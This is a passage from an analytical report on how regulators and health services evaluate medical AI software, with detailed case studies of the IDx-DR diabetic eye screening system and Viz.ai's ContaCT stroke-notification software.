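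Makers need more evidence for products in higher categories. According to the WHO, the IMDRF proposes that the maker of a new category I tool, if it has evidence of analytical validity, collect data on performance in real use and demonstrate the clinical association. In higher categories, the maker also needs evidence from clinical evaluation. But the WHO found no universal agreement on how much clinical evidence a new AI tool needs before use. The table therefore ranks products but does not specify what kind of study a regulator should require or how many patients it should include.

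### The stages of evaluation

The joint group's clinical evaluation experts divided the work into four phases, which cover the same span as the 2021 framework. ITU's *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023) lists what each phase requires.

| Phase | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Purpose and suitability | The problem, intended use, expected benefits and possible harms; security and compatibility with other systems; tests with users |
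| Algorithmic validation | A description of the model and its data; results on internal and independent external data; comparison with standard care and, where relevant, other AI systems |
| Clinical validation | A clinical study with a relevant comparator, a meaningful endpoint and steps to minimize bias |
| Deployment and ongoing evaluation | Monitoring of performance and effects; audits of how errors and harm occurred |

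Evaluators also consider ethics and cost throughout. The FDA only has to decide whether a device's probable benefits outweigh its risks, but a health ministry has to ask whether the same money would do more good elsewhere.

The WHO follows this sequence in its 2023 publication, and begins with the intended use because the performance of an AI system depends on its training data, the clinical setting and the people who use it, as well as on its code. Developers should describe:

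- the setting, including the country or region and the type of clinic or hospital
- the patients, including age, gender, race, ethnicity, other illnesses, and the type and severity of disease
- the user, who may be a health worker or a patient
- the clinical situation.

From this description, users can learn where the tool is safe, and regulators can judge whether the developer tested it under the right conditions.

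If a tool is known to perform differently in different places, the statement of intended use should include this. The WHO gives the example of a symptom checker used in a region where different diseases are common. Software trained on data from patients in a country without malaria may give too little weight to malaria as a cause of fever. Regulators may also ask whether the developer has identified situations in which the tool should not be used, for instance because the training data included too few of certain kinds of patients.

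The WHO allows developers to consider evidence from similar products. It notes that tools for reading retinal photographs have performed similarly in different populations. Such evidence could spare a developer some repeated work, but it is weaker than a test of the product itself, because two models that do the same job may rely on different features of the image, and one of those features may look different in a new population while the other does not.

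### Training data and external validation

Developers should tell users the size of the training dataset, where the data came from, which patients it includes, and what the inputs and outputs were. The WHO cites a Stanford University study that found that diagnostic AI tools in the United States relied heavily on data from patients in just three states.

When experts label the images, the WHO, like the FDA, considers their number and qualifications important. It adds that label quality also depends on whether the experts' judgments correlate with what later happens to the patients.

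The next step is external validation, a test on data not used to build the model. The WHO wants these data to represent the patients and setting in the intended use. The developer then compares the results with an accepted standard, such as human performance on a similar task or an established statistical model. The performance required depends on the tool's role, and may differ between screening and diagnostic tools.

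Developers could do well on a public dataset by adjusting their models to it, so the WHO suggests that health services and other buyers keep hidden test sets. It cites a scheme in the United Kingdom that had nationally representative data for some common uses. Even a hidden set becomes less useful if developers submit repeated versions and keep whichever scores best.

Good test data are hardest to find where health services are weakest. If few patients in a district get a scan or a biopsy, few records contain a confirmed diagnosis to test the software against. These records may also leave out people who could not reach a clinic, so testing on them would provide little evidence of how well the software works for the patients who might gain most from it.

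The WHO and the FDA use validation terms differently, which can mislead people who read both documents. The WHO uses "analytical validation" for any test done on data without an interventional or clinical study. If a developer ran the heart-trace software on archived recordings and compared its results with confirmed diagnoses, the WHO would call this analytical validation, while the FDA could accept it as clinical validation. The ITU lists reader studies under algorithmic validation. A ministry told that a product is "clinically validated" should therefore ask what the study involved.

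### Clinical validation in the place of use

The WHO asks developers to clinically validate their software in conditions similar to those of its intended use, including the skills of the health workers, the internet bandwidth and the flow of data between systems. It asks for this because accuracy on stored data doesn't show what happens when people use the software. For example, nurses may ignore the results, a slow connection may delay the results until the patient has gone home, or extra referrals may overwhelm a region's only cardiologist.

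The WHO calls randomized trials the "gold standard" for comparing clinical performance. To test the heart-trace software, investigators could randomly assign some practices to use it and others to continue usual care, then count strokes in both groups. Random assignment should roughly balance other differences between the groups.

A trial meant to guide practice should measure something that matters to patients, such as illness or death. When that would take too long, or the event is rare, investigators may have to use a surrogate, an earlier result that stands in for the outcome of interest. In a trial of software that detects atrial fibrillation, new diagnoses would appear much sooner than prevented strokes, but an increase in diagnoses wouldn't prove that the software prevented strokes. Some of the extra patients diagnosed might have episodes so brief that treatment helps them little.

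The WHO considers a randomized trial potentially appropriate for the highest-risk tools with no track record in the setting, or when a large national buyer wants proof before it spends public money, but does not recommend one for every product. Trials can be slow and expensive, and their participants may differ from ordinary patients. For other products, the WHO suggests that developers could study the software prospectively in real use, with a comparison group, accepted outcome measures and systematic safety reports. Such studies are easier to arrange, but if the clinics that volunteer for new software are also better run, their better results may be wrongly attributed to the software.

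### Monitoring after deployment

The WHO wants manufacturers to look actively for problems, whereas regulators have often relied on reports of harm to find faulty devices. It wants closer monitoring for a defined period after a high-risk tool goes into use. It also wants at least a minimum evaluation at each site, because local equipment or patients may expose a weakness that earlier tests missed. The WHO raises the possibility of releasing some products first to "AI-ready" institutions, which would need strict monitoring and a backup in case the software failed.

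Monitoring accuracy requires new reference diagnoses, and the WHO warns that collecting and labeling them will take significant investment. A small clinic could more easily track how many recordings the software rejects and how many patients it flags. A sudden change in either number would be a reason to investigate, though steady numbers would not prove that the software was still accurate.

### What the IMDRF's 2026 draft adds

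The 2026 draft is for manufacturers and builds on ten principles of good machine learning practice from the IMDRF (2025). It covers a device from planning to withdrawal. The draft is neither regulation nor guidance, and each country can decide how much of it to adopt.

On intended use, the IMDRF advises manufacturers to start with the clinical objective, the current standard of care, the users and their workflow, and then to ask whether an AI model is the right tool. For some medical uses, the risks and practical difficulties of AI may outweigh its benefits, and rule-based software may be a better choice.

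The draft also separates external validation, which tests whether the model still works on new data, from clinical evaluation, which covers the whole product, its users and their workflow.

The same model can produce several types of output, and evaluators may need to test each type differently. The IMDRF gives the example of a thermometer that could report a temperature in degrees, a category such as "normal" or "fever," or a positive or negative result for fever. An error of 0.2 degrees hardly matters in the first version, but in the other two it could change the result for a patient close to the threshold.

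Evaluators of software that detects cancer on scans might focus on whether its output is accurate and clinically useful. An automated insulin system may contain a model that predicts blood sugar, but the patient depends on the dose the whole system delivers, so evaluators may need to measure whether patients' outcomes improve.

The IMDRF lists several study designs, including retrospective studies, simulations and prospective studies in the intended setting. In a silent study, the software runs on live cases but clinicians don't see its output. Such a study can reveal missing data or unexpected equipment without putting patients at risk from wrong advice, but it can't show how clinicians would respond to the output. If the software supports a human decision, the manufacturer should also consider studying the person and the software together.

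Whether the measured performance is good enough depends on how serious the condition is, whether a later test would catch an error, and whether treatment can begin without a clinician's review. The IMDRF adds that the judgment is harder when one person uses a device repeatedly. For example, someone without atrial fibrillation might have a monthly check using software with 90% specificity. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. Errors in the same person are rarely independent, because whatever caused a false alarm in January may still be present in February. The manufacturer would need data from repeated use to estimate the actual chance.

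The draft's appendix on metrics is less helpful. Its examples include accuracy (the share of all results that are right), precision (another name for positive predictive value), recall (another name for sensitivity), the area under the ROC curve and mean squared error. They also include the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity shows how much the choice of metric matters. In the example from the first section, 20% of patients in a specialist clinic have the disease, compared with 1% of people in a screening program.

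| | Specialist clinic | Screening program |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| F1 score | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy if the software calls everyone healthy | 80% | 99% |

In screening, software that never finds a case has higher accuracy than the real test. The F1 score reflects the large number of false alarms, but it gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed case, which is wrong for many clinical uses. The IMDRF says metrics should suit the intended use, but its appendix doesn't explain which metrics suit which uses, and its examples omit specificity and calibration. The FDA's draft is more useful here because it matches measures to types of output.

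For large language models, which generate text, the IMDRF mentions perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word. A model that scores well on perplexity can still give dangerous advice.

### How the WHO's advice differs from the FDA's

The WHO and the FDA agree on much of the basic method, including independent test data, representative patients and a clear intended use. They differ more on when to ask for a randomized trial. For diagnostic products, the FDA's draft relies mainly on standalone tests and reader studies, and the agency asks for evidence on patient outcomes mostly when the maker claims to improve them. The WHO suggests that, whatever the maker claims, a trial may be appropriate if the product is high-risk, has no track record in the setting, or is being considered for a large purchase.

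This makes sense for a government that pays for care, because it can't tell from sensitivity and specificity whether patients will live longer if it buys software instead of hiring nurses. But the WHO also noted in 2023 that investigators had completed or begun recruiting for only a few randomized trials of medical AI. A ministry that insisted on a trial for every product would have had few products to choose from.

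The FDA and WHO also differ on local testing. The FDA can authorize a device for the whole country on data from a few sites. The WHO suggests that a regulator relying on a foreign review could run a second validation on local data, to check that performance matches the original results. The IMDRF also recommends checks at deployment. In simple cases, running the software on the site's past records may be enough. If the workflow is complex or the inputs vary widely, the site may need a trial period with close human oversight.

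Local tests can be too small to detect anything but large problems. Suppose a hospital tests the heart-trace software on 50 patients with confirmed atrial fibrillation, and the software flags 45 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 96%. That result is reassuring if the concern is a fall to 60%, but a test this small could easily miss a fall from 90% to 85%. If 2% of eligible patients have the condition, the hospital would need to examine about 2,500 people to find those 50. Several hospitals could share the work if their patients and equipment are similar enough to combine the results.

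The WHO also pays more attention to places with few specialists. In rich countries, AI usually assists a professional, but in poorer ones it may do the work of a specialist who isn't there. The WHO warns that an evaluation from a rich country may therefore be the wrong basis for a decision in a poor one. For example, a reader study might show that radiologists find more cancers with a program's help, but a clinic with no radiologist would need to know how accurate the program is by itself, and whether patients can reach a hospital for a biopsy after a positive result.

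### When regulators have few staff

This advice may change little in the countries that need it most. Checking a dataset or a trial design takes statisticians, clinicians and engineers, and the WHO acknowledges that some countries have no dedicated regulator for medical devices. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the publication, which mostly lists points to consider and sets no minimum accuracy or sample size. The WHO is also concerned that developers may not adapt or test their products for poorer settings if those markets are less attractive.

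One option is reliance, in which a regulator uses another regulator's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. Some countries with limited capacity already tend to do this. In its draft, the IMDRF supports reliance and says clinical findings may sometimes apply in another country if the documented characteristics of patients, diseases and medical practice are similar. If a population was under-represented in the original data, the manufacturer may need further local validation or a smaller "bridging" study to support use in that population.

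Reliance can save a lot of work on questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as whether the software calculates correctly or the manufacturer keeps proper records. It helps less with accuracy in local patients, and it may not help at all if the local use differs from the use the first regulator reviewed. An FDA clearance can also be a limited basis for reliance, because a 510(k) review compares the product with a predicate instead of judging it independently. If the manufacturer has since updated the software under a predetermined change control plan, the version on sale may not be the one the FDA examined. A relying country should find out which version it is getting and what evidence supports the changes.

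The WHO's suggestion of a second, local validation would fill part of this gap, but it requires some of the staff and data that these countries lack. The WHO accepts that these countries can't test everything, and proposes that they start with the tools likely to be most valuable locally and build datasets for those. Independent hidden test sets could be especially useful to countries with no regulatory process, which could use them to check a product without repeating the whole review.

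Governments also have power as buyers. The WHO cites the example of a guide from the UK's National Health Service with ten questions for anyone buying AI products. A ministry with no device regulator could still make payment depend on a local test, a named software version and regular reports on performance. The supplier would be contractually required to meet those terms, even though the advice behind them is not binding.

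## Software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of vision loss in working-age Americans. Treatment works best before patients notice symptoms, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have these examinations on schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

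The company IDx built software to check for diabetic eye disease in the clinics where patients already go for their diabetes. In April 2018 the FDA authorized the product, IDx-DR, through the De Novo route for new types of device. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. The company, now Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore.

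A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centered on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the photographs are good enough. Separate detectors then look for known signs of the disease, such as small hemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another model combines their findings into one result for the patient. The result is either more than mild retinopathy detected, with an instruction to refer the patient to an eye care professional, or negative, with an instruction to rescreen in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

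### From the indications to the trial

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of its decision. The device is for health care providers to "automatically detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy" in adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with one camera model. Each part of this intended use matches a design choice in the pivotal trial, the main study behind the application.

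| Part of the indications | What the investigators did |
|---|---|
| Adults | Enrolled people aged 22 to 84 |
| Diagnosed with diabetes | Required a diagnosis that met standard criteria, mostly blood tests |
| No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Also excluded people with past retinal treatment or symptoms such as persistent blurred vision |
| Used by health care providers | Had existing staff at 10 primary care practices take the photographs |
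| Topcon NW400 camera | Used this model for every photograph the software analyzed |
| Detects more than mild retinopathy | Compared each result with expert grading of the same patient's eyes |

The operators had to attest that they had never photographed an eye. They received four hours of training and no more during the study.

The investigators also ran a precision study, in which three operators using two NW400 cameras put each of 24 participants through the whole procedure 10 times. For 23 participants, every usable set of photographs gave the same result, and for the other, one of the ten results differed.

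None of this covers a different camera, so the company ran another prospective study when it developed a handheld version that takes only one photograph per eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study, which took place at eight primary care sites in 2023.

### The pivotal trial

IDx funded the trial and designed it with advice from the FDA. Abràmoff, the paper's first author, is an investor in the company and one of its directors. To limit the company's influence, a contractor locked the software before the study began and kept the results from IDx until the end.

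The investigators enrolled 900 people between January and July 2017. Partway through, they began seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases of eye disease to measure sensitivity. They had planned a statistical correction because this change could distort specificity.

For the reference standard, certified photographers took wide-field stereo photographs and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show swelling in the retina, of each patient's eyes. Three readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded the photographs on an established severity scale without seeing the software's results, and their majority grade was final. "More than mild" meant level 35 or above on that scale, or swelling of the macula, in at least one eye.

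Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 819 had both a result from the software and a grade from the reading center.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% |
| Patients who could be imaged | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% | 80% |

The 85% sensitivity target was less demanding than it looks, because the statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. It ruled out both. In its 2025 draft, the FDA typically suggests comparing the lower limit with the target itself. Under that approach, the device would have passed on specificity but failed on sensitivity, where its lower limit was 81.8%.

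The software missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, but few of those 25 were in immediate danger. The photographs showed vision-threatening disease in 38 people, and the software flagged 37 of them. OCT scans revealed swelling at the center of the macula in 19 people, but the reading center had seen it in the photographs of only six. The software flagged 16 of the 19. Its overall sensitivity was 85.9% with the OCT cases included.

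An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues expected sensitivity to be lower in the trial. In the laboratory study, experts had judged the same ordinary photographs as the software, while in the trial the reading center saw more than twice as much of the retina as the software did. The trial's newly trained staff also took poorer pictures than professionals, and its patients were less selected.

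### Why the trial had no comparison with doctors

Nobody in a primary care office interprets IDx-DR's photographs, so a reader study, which tests whether software improves doctors' readings, would not have applied. The software's results had to be accurate when a novice took the pictures, and testing its standalone performance in the intended setting measures that. The FDA could also judge the consequences of errors without a doctor in the study. A false positive leads to an eye examination, which the patient should be having every year anyway. A false negative delays care, but the disease usually progresses slowly, and the next screening may still catch it.

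A comparison with eye specialists could still have been informative, since a buyer may want to know whether the software does better. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% on the same severity scale. Those doctors saw different patients, so the figures don't prove that the software is better. The specialist's accuracy matters less for the many patients who would otherwise have no examination.

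The FDA's reasoning about false negatives has a weakness because it relies on annual eye examinations to find retinopathy in some of the patients the software misses. IDx built the product for people who often skip these examinations, and a negative result may give them another reason to skip them.

### Patients without a usable result

The main analysis left out 73 people, 40 because the reading center had no complete grade for them and 33 because the software rejected their photographs. The published worst-case analysis covers only the 40 and assumes that the reading center would have contradicted the software every time, which lowers sensitivity to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%. Both figures still pass the statistical test, although sensitivity falls below the 85% target. The FDA's summary gives the split as 40 and 33 in one passage but 35 and 38 in another.

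Ten of the 33 rejected cases had more than mild disease. If those ten count as missed, the software found 173 of 208 such cases, or 83%. If staff refer everyone without a result, as the label instructs, all ten reach a specialist and the figure is 88%.

Cloudy lenses were much more common among the 73 than among the other patients. Black patients made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the rest. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but if race made no difference, a gap this large would arise in only about one study in a thousand. The published table doesn't show how many of these patients lacked a result from the software and how many lacked a grade.

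### The special controls

The De Novo decision created a device type, "retinal diagnostic software device," with special controls that also apply to later products. eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, lists them. The maker must:

- document the software, including its algorithms, cybersecurity, the effects of camera hardware and the handling of failures
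- measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values for each endpoint, with confidence intervals, under the expected conditions of use
- justify any assumption that several samples from one patient are independent
- measure how much results vary with the user and the camera
- provide a training program and test its effect on users' performance
- have a protocol for deciding which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness
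- describe the clinical testing on the label, explain how to take good images, and warn that the device gives only a screening diagnosis and that follow-up care is critical.

Most of these requirements follow from the intended use. For example, a program that read images taken by a hospital's professional photographers would have less need for a training course. The list sets no minimum accuracy, and it doesn't require postmarket monitoring or checks on whether patients receive the follow-up care mentioned in the warning.

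Two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, are also on the US market, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. In three studies with more than 1,200 patients, the makers of AEYE-DS used the same target condition and also compared their software with a reading center (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*).

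### Accuracy and unusable images in ordinary care

Later studies of IDx-DR mostly support its accuracy when it gives a result. Agarwal, Bushi and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of IDX-DR for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, pooled 13 studies with 13,233 participants and found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 91%. The confidence interval for sensitivity was wide, from 82% to 99%. Galindez, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, judged the software reliable in 225 patients in New Orleans, 69% of them African American.

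How often the software gives a result varies much more. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested it on 875 patients in a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not take a photograph of 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected the photographs of another 26.1%, leaving 63.4% with a result.

That is far below the 96.1% in the pivotal US trial, but the procedures were different. The German staff did not use eye drops to widen the pupils, partly because the drops can be dangerous for some patients, and they could not retake photographs that the software had rejected. In the US trial, staff could make up to three attempts, then use drops and try again. Only 64.7% of the US patients completed the procedure on the first attempt, almost the same as the share of German patients who got a result. The trial's high success rate therefore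 seems to depend on repeat photographs and eye drops as much as on the software, and a clinic without time for either is unlikely to match it.

The hospital's patients also differed from those in the US indications. The youngest was eight, some had already been treated for retinopathy, and staff used a second camera model for some of them. The software gave the same severity grade as an ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2% of the patients with a result, a higher grade in 41.0% and a lower one in 4.8%. Most of its errors would therefore lead to extra referrals. But patients with macular swelling or severe retinopathy were among the hardest to photograph, so these percentages exclude many of the people who most need care.

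With practice, one medical student's share of rejected cases fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, but it rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months. Staff at a small clinic that screens a few patients a month might have trouble keeping up the skill.

Other products accept photographs they should reject. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, studied the RetinaLyze system in 10 Danish general practices. Specialists considered 18.6% of the images ungradable, but the software flagged none of them. It detected retinopathy of any severity in 14 of the 19 images that showed it, a sensitivity of 73.7% (confidence interval 51% to 88%). Its specificity was 90.2%, but only 31% of its positive results were correct because so few of the patients had retinopathy.

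At an Indian community health center, experts found 50 eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts. The software identified only 8% of the 50 as ungradable, according to *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*. Its sensitivity was 78.9% for disease that needed referral and 26.5% for swelling of the macula. A clinic that relied on the software might send patients home with a negative result based on a photograph that specialists would consider ungradable.

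### Whether referred patients are seen

A correct referral helps only if the patient attends the eye appointment, and in New Orleans, 29.8% of the patients with a positive result did not.

AI screening may improve attendance at referral appointments. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, combined six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening as after the usual process (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rated the evidence as low-certainty because the results varied widely and studies with less favorable results may have gone unpublished. In two of the studies, clinics also sent reminders or made scheduling calls, which may explain part of the increase.

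The largest effect came from a randomized trial of IDx-DR in young people with diabetes, although the FDA's indications cover only adults. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports that 16 of 25 patients (64%) saw an eye specialist after a positive result from the software. In the control group, doctors referred all 83 patients for a routine examination, and 18 (22%) went. Part of the difference is that the first group had just heard that something might be wrong, while the control group had been told to have a check-up. That is an advantage of screening first, but it doesn't mean that patients are more likely to follow a referral from software than the same referral from a doctor.

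A trial in Rwanda separated the two effects better. All the patients had AI screening, and those with a positive result were told either at once or three to five days later, after a human had graded the images. Attendance was 51.5% among those told at once and 39.6% among those told later. The benefit came from speed, so a clinic whose human grader could answer immediately might achieve the same.

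Among 3,745 patients who came to the Johns Hopkins Medicine eye institute for specialist care, 64.9% of those referred after AI screening were African American, compared with 44.4% of those referred by a primary care doctor (*AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities*, Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2026). This is encouraging because African Americans are less likely than other patients to have annual examinations. The association remained after the investigators adjusted for social and clinical differences, but Leong, Wolf and colleagues call the analysis exploratory in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026). The study included only patients who came to the institute, so it can't show what share of referred patients never came.

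### Is accuracy enough to prevent blindness?

Accuracy was a reasonable standard for IDx's claim that its software detects disease. IDx did not claim that the software prevents blindness, and there was already good evidence that finding and treating retinopathy early saves sight. But when the FDA weighed the device's risks, it also counted the "potential prevention of significant vision loss" as a benefit, and that benefit depends on the care patients receive after the result.

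If 100 people with more than mild retinopathy took the test, about 61 would reach a specialist, given the trial's sensitivity and the attendance rate in New Orleans. Raising sensitivity to 95% would increase that number to 67, while raising attendance to 90% instead would increase it to 78. A health service that already has accurate software may therefore gain more from booking the appointment before the patient leaves than from buying slightly more sensitive software.

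The software can also miss other causes of blindness. In the US trial, it did not flag 6 of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, because IDx did not design it to do so. In the Danish study, ophthalmologists noted findings unrelated to retinopathy in 96 of 183 patients, though many were minor or uncertain. According to the FDA's 2018 announcement, reprinted by Drug Discovery and Development, patients still need complete eye examinations at ages 40 and 60, and whenever they have symptoms.

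No study has measured the direct effect on vision. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes* describes a simulation in which 1,535 of every 100,000 people had vision loss after five years with AI screening, compared with 1,625 with examinations by eye care providers. If the true difference were that small, a randomized trial would need roughly 300,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The effect could be larger where few people have examinations now, but a trial would still take years. Investigators could more easily count how many patients start treatment within a few months of a positive result, which is a much more direct indicator of whether screening saves sight than sensitivity is.

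## Software that alerts specialists to a possible stroke

Two months before it authorized IDx-DR, the FDA authorized ContaCT, AI software from Viz.ai with a much smaller role. ContaCT checks scans for a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries that is a common cause of stroke. Specialists can often remove the clot through a catheter, a procedure called thrombectomy, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. Usually a radiologist reads the scan and then calls the specialist. ContaCT alerts the specialist while the radiologist is still reading the scan.

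The FDA granted the De Novo request in February 2018, and the company has since renamed the product Viz LVO.

### A notification and nothing more

The full indications in the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces as *DEN170073*, describe ContaCT as a "notification-only, parallel workflow tool" for hospital networks and trained clinicians. Its findings are "not for diagnostic use beyond notification," and clinicians should not rely on it "to make or confirm diagnosis."

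The software analyzes CT angiograms, scans taken after an injection of dye that makes the arteries visible. It receives a copy of each scan, rejects any that are incomplete or of poor quality, and measures how far the dye extends through the large arteries. If the filled length is below a fixed threshold of 60 mm, it sends an alert to the specialist's phone with a compressed preview. The specialist must then examine the full images on a diagnostic workstation. The original scan stays in the radiologist's queue whether or not the software sends an alert.

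### The evidence for authorization

Viz.ai tested the software on 300 stored scans from two US sites. About half of the scans showed a blockage, and neuroradiologists' readings were the reference standard. Sensitivity was 87.8% (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and specificity was 89.6% (83.7% to 93.9%). The FDA says both figures exceeded the preset goals, but it removed the goals from the public summary.

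The company also compared how soon the specialist was told about a blockage. Radiologists had recorded the time of their call for only 85 of the 300 scans, and 44 of those showed a blockage that the software also flagged. In these 44 cases, the radiologist notified the specialist an average of 58.7 minutes after the scan, compared with 7.3 minutes for ContaCT. ContaCT's alert came first in 42 cases.

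This comparison favors the software. It leaves out the blockages that the software missed, where the gain would have been zero, and counting those would reduce the average gain from 51 minutes to about 45. The software's times also come from the test on stored scans and stop when the alert goes out, although a busy specialist may not look at it immediately. The FDA acknowledged that using only 44 cases could introduce bias, but considered the difference too large for bias to explain.

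### Why speed mattered and a reader study did not

ContaCT is meant to help by alerting specialists sooner, so the FDA needed evidence that it saves time. Accuracy alone could not have shown a benefit, because radiologists read every scan anyway and might find all the same blockages.

The agency relied on published research to link faster treatment to better health. One study it cites estimated that each minute saved between the start of a stroke and treatment adds an average of 4.2 days of healthy life. At that rate, notifying the specialist 51 minutes sooner would add about seven months, but only if treatment also began 51 minutes sooner, which Viz.ai's study did not test.

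Viz.ai did not run a reader study because, according to the summary, the device's only diagnostic output is the notification. The FDA's reasoning depends on what happens after each possible result.

| Result | What the FDA expects to happen |
|---|---|
| Blockage, alert sent | The specialist gets involved sooner |
| No blockage, alert sent | The specialist spends a little time on the scan and dismisses it |
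| Blockage, no alert | The radiologist finds the blockage in the usual way |
| No blockage, no alert | Usual care continues |

In its summary, the FDA concluded that a missed blockage poses "no risk compared to standard of care." But it listed the possibility that clinicians will use the alerts for diagnosis among the device's risks, and relied on testing and labeling to control that risk.

A maker that instead wants its software to help clinicians interpret the same scans has to show whether they are more accurate with it. For example, *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* describes a test of Brainomix's e-CTA in which 21 British clinicians read 20 cases with and without the software, and were more accurate with it.

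### How later products followed

The De Novo decision created a device type that other companies could use. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) limits this type to software that helps prioritize images by notifying clinicians. Such software can't mark a location on the image or remove a case from the reading queue, and usual care must remain the default for every patient.

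The special controls require makers to describe the algorithm, report its standalone performance, and test enough cases from important subgroups to estimate how well it works in each. Makers must also show "effective triage"; the FDA's example is a shorter time until particular clinicians review the images. The label must describe the intended patients, the compatible scanners, and the situations in which the software may fail. The controls do not set a minimum accuracy or require evidence that patient outcomes improve.

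A later maker can use ContaCT as a predicate and file a 510(k) with this evidence. The device type covers radiological images in general, so it now includes products well beyond stroke. Innolitics reports that one maker tested its mammogram-sorting software on 1,255 mammograms. Sensitivity was 86.9%, specificity was 88.5%, and average processing time was 3.35 minutes. Processing time is a weaker measure than the one Viz.ai used, because how much sooner a radiologist looks at a flagged mammogram depends on the length of the queue and how staff respond to the flag.

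### When no alert arrives

A narrow intended use can reduce the evidence a maker must provide without changing how people use the software. ContaCT's maker did not have to show what clinicians do with its output, because the output was considered only a prompt. But a stroke team that receives alerts for most blockages may start to treat a missing alert as a negative result. The team would then be using the software to rule out disease, a diagnostic use that the FDA never reviewed.

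Four years after the authorization, the FDA sent health care providers a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). The agency wrote that information from actual use suggested they might not know what such software was for, and that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. It also reminded them that a patient may have a blockage even if the software doesn't flag the scan. In *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the radiologist Vivek Bansal told Diagnostic Imaging that any over-reliance on the software may come from teams trying to do their best for a patient under time pressure.

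The table below shows why the habit would be easy to acquire. It assumes that 100 of every 1,000 scanned patients have a blockage. The first column uses the accuracy from Viz.ai's study, and the second lowers the sensitivity to 60%.

| | Sensitivity 87.8% | Sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, blockage | 88 | 60 |
| Alert, no blockage | 94 | 94 |
| No alert, blockage | 12 | 40 |
| No alert, no blockage | 806 | 806 |
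| Share of patients without an alert who have a blockage | 1.5% | 4.7% |

Even with the lower sensitivity, a clinician who assumed that no alert meant no blockage would be right about 95% of the time. The clinician's own experience would therefore do little to correct this assumption, even though the software would miss four in ten blockages.

The 60% figure is realistic if the team needs to detect blockages in all the large arteries. *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence* (Kunst et al., 2023) checked two products at two stroke centers against the original radiology reports. One product's published sensitivity and specificity were identical to ContaCT's. In 642 cases, that product's sensitivity was 90.7% for the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, better than its maker reported. Its sensitivity fell to 76.4% with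 the next branches of the middle cerebral artery included, and to 59.4% with all the arteries near the base of the brain included. The other product's sensitivity fell similarly, from 85.3% to 59.9%.

The first product's instructions did not specify which arteries its accuracy figures covered. ContaCT's indications limit the software's role precisely but are similarly vague about arteries, referring only to a "suspected large vessel occlusion." A specialist can't judge what a missing alert means without knowing which arteries the software checks. The FDA's letter tells providers to check the label or ask the manufacturer.

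The software can also send no alert because it produced no result, which happened in 20 of the 642 cases at one hospital and in 79 of 704 at the other. A specialist waiting for an alert may be unable to tell these cases from those in which the software found nothing.

### Does normal reading catch what the software misses?

The main reply to this criticism is that a radiologist still reads every scan. If that reading is as careful and prompt as before, a missing alert leaves the patient no worse off, and a reader study would have added little. This reply is sound for a hospital that follows the label, but less convincing where the radiologist's report takes an hour and a tired doctor has to decide in the meantime whether to wake the specialist.

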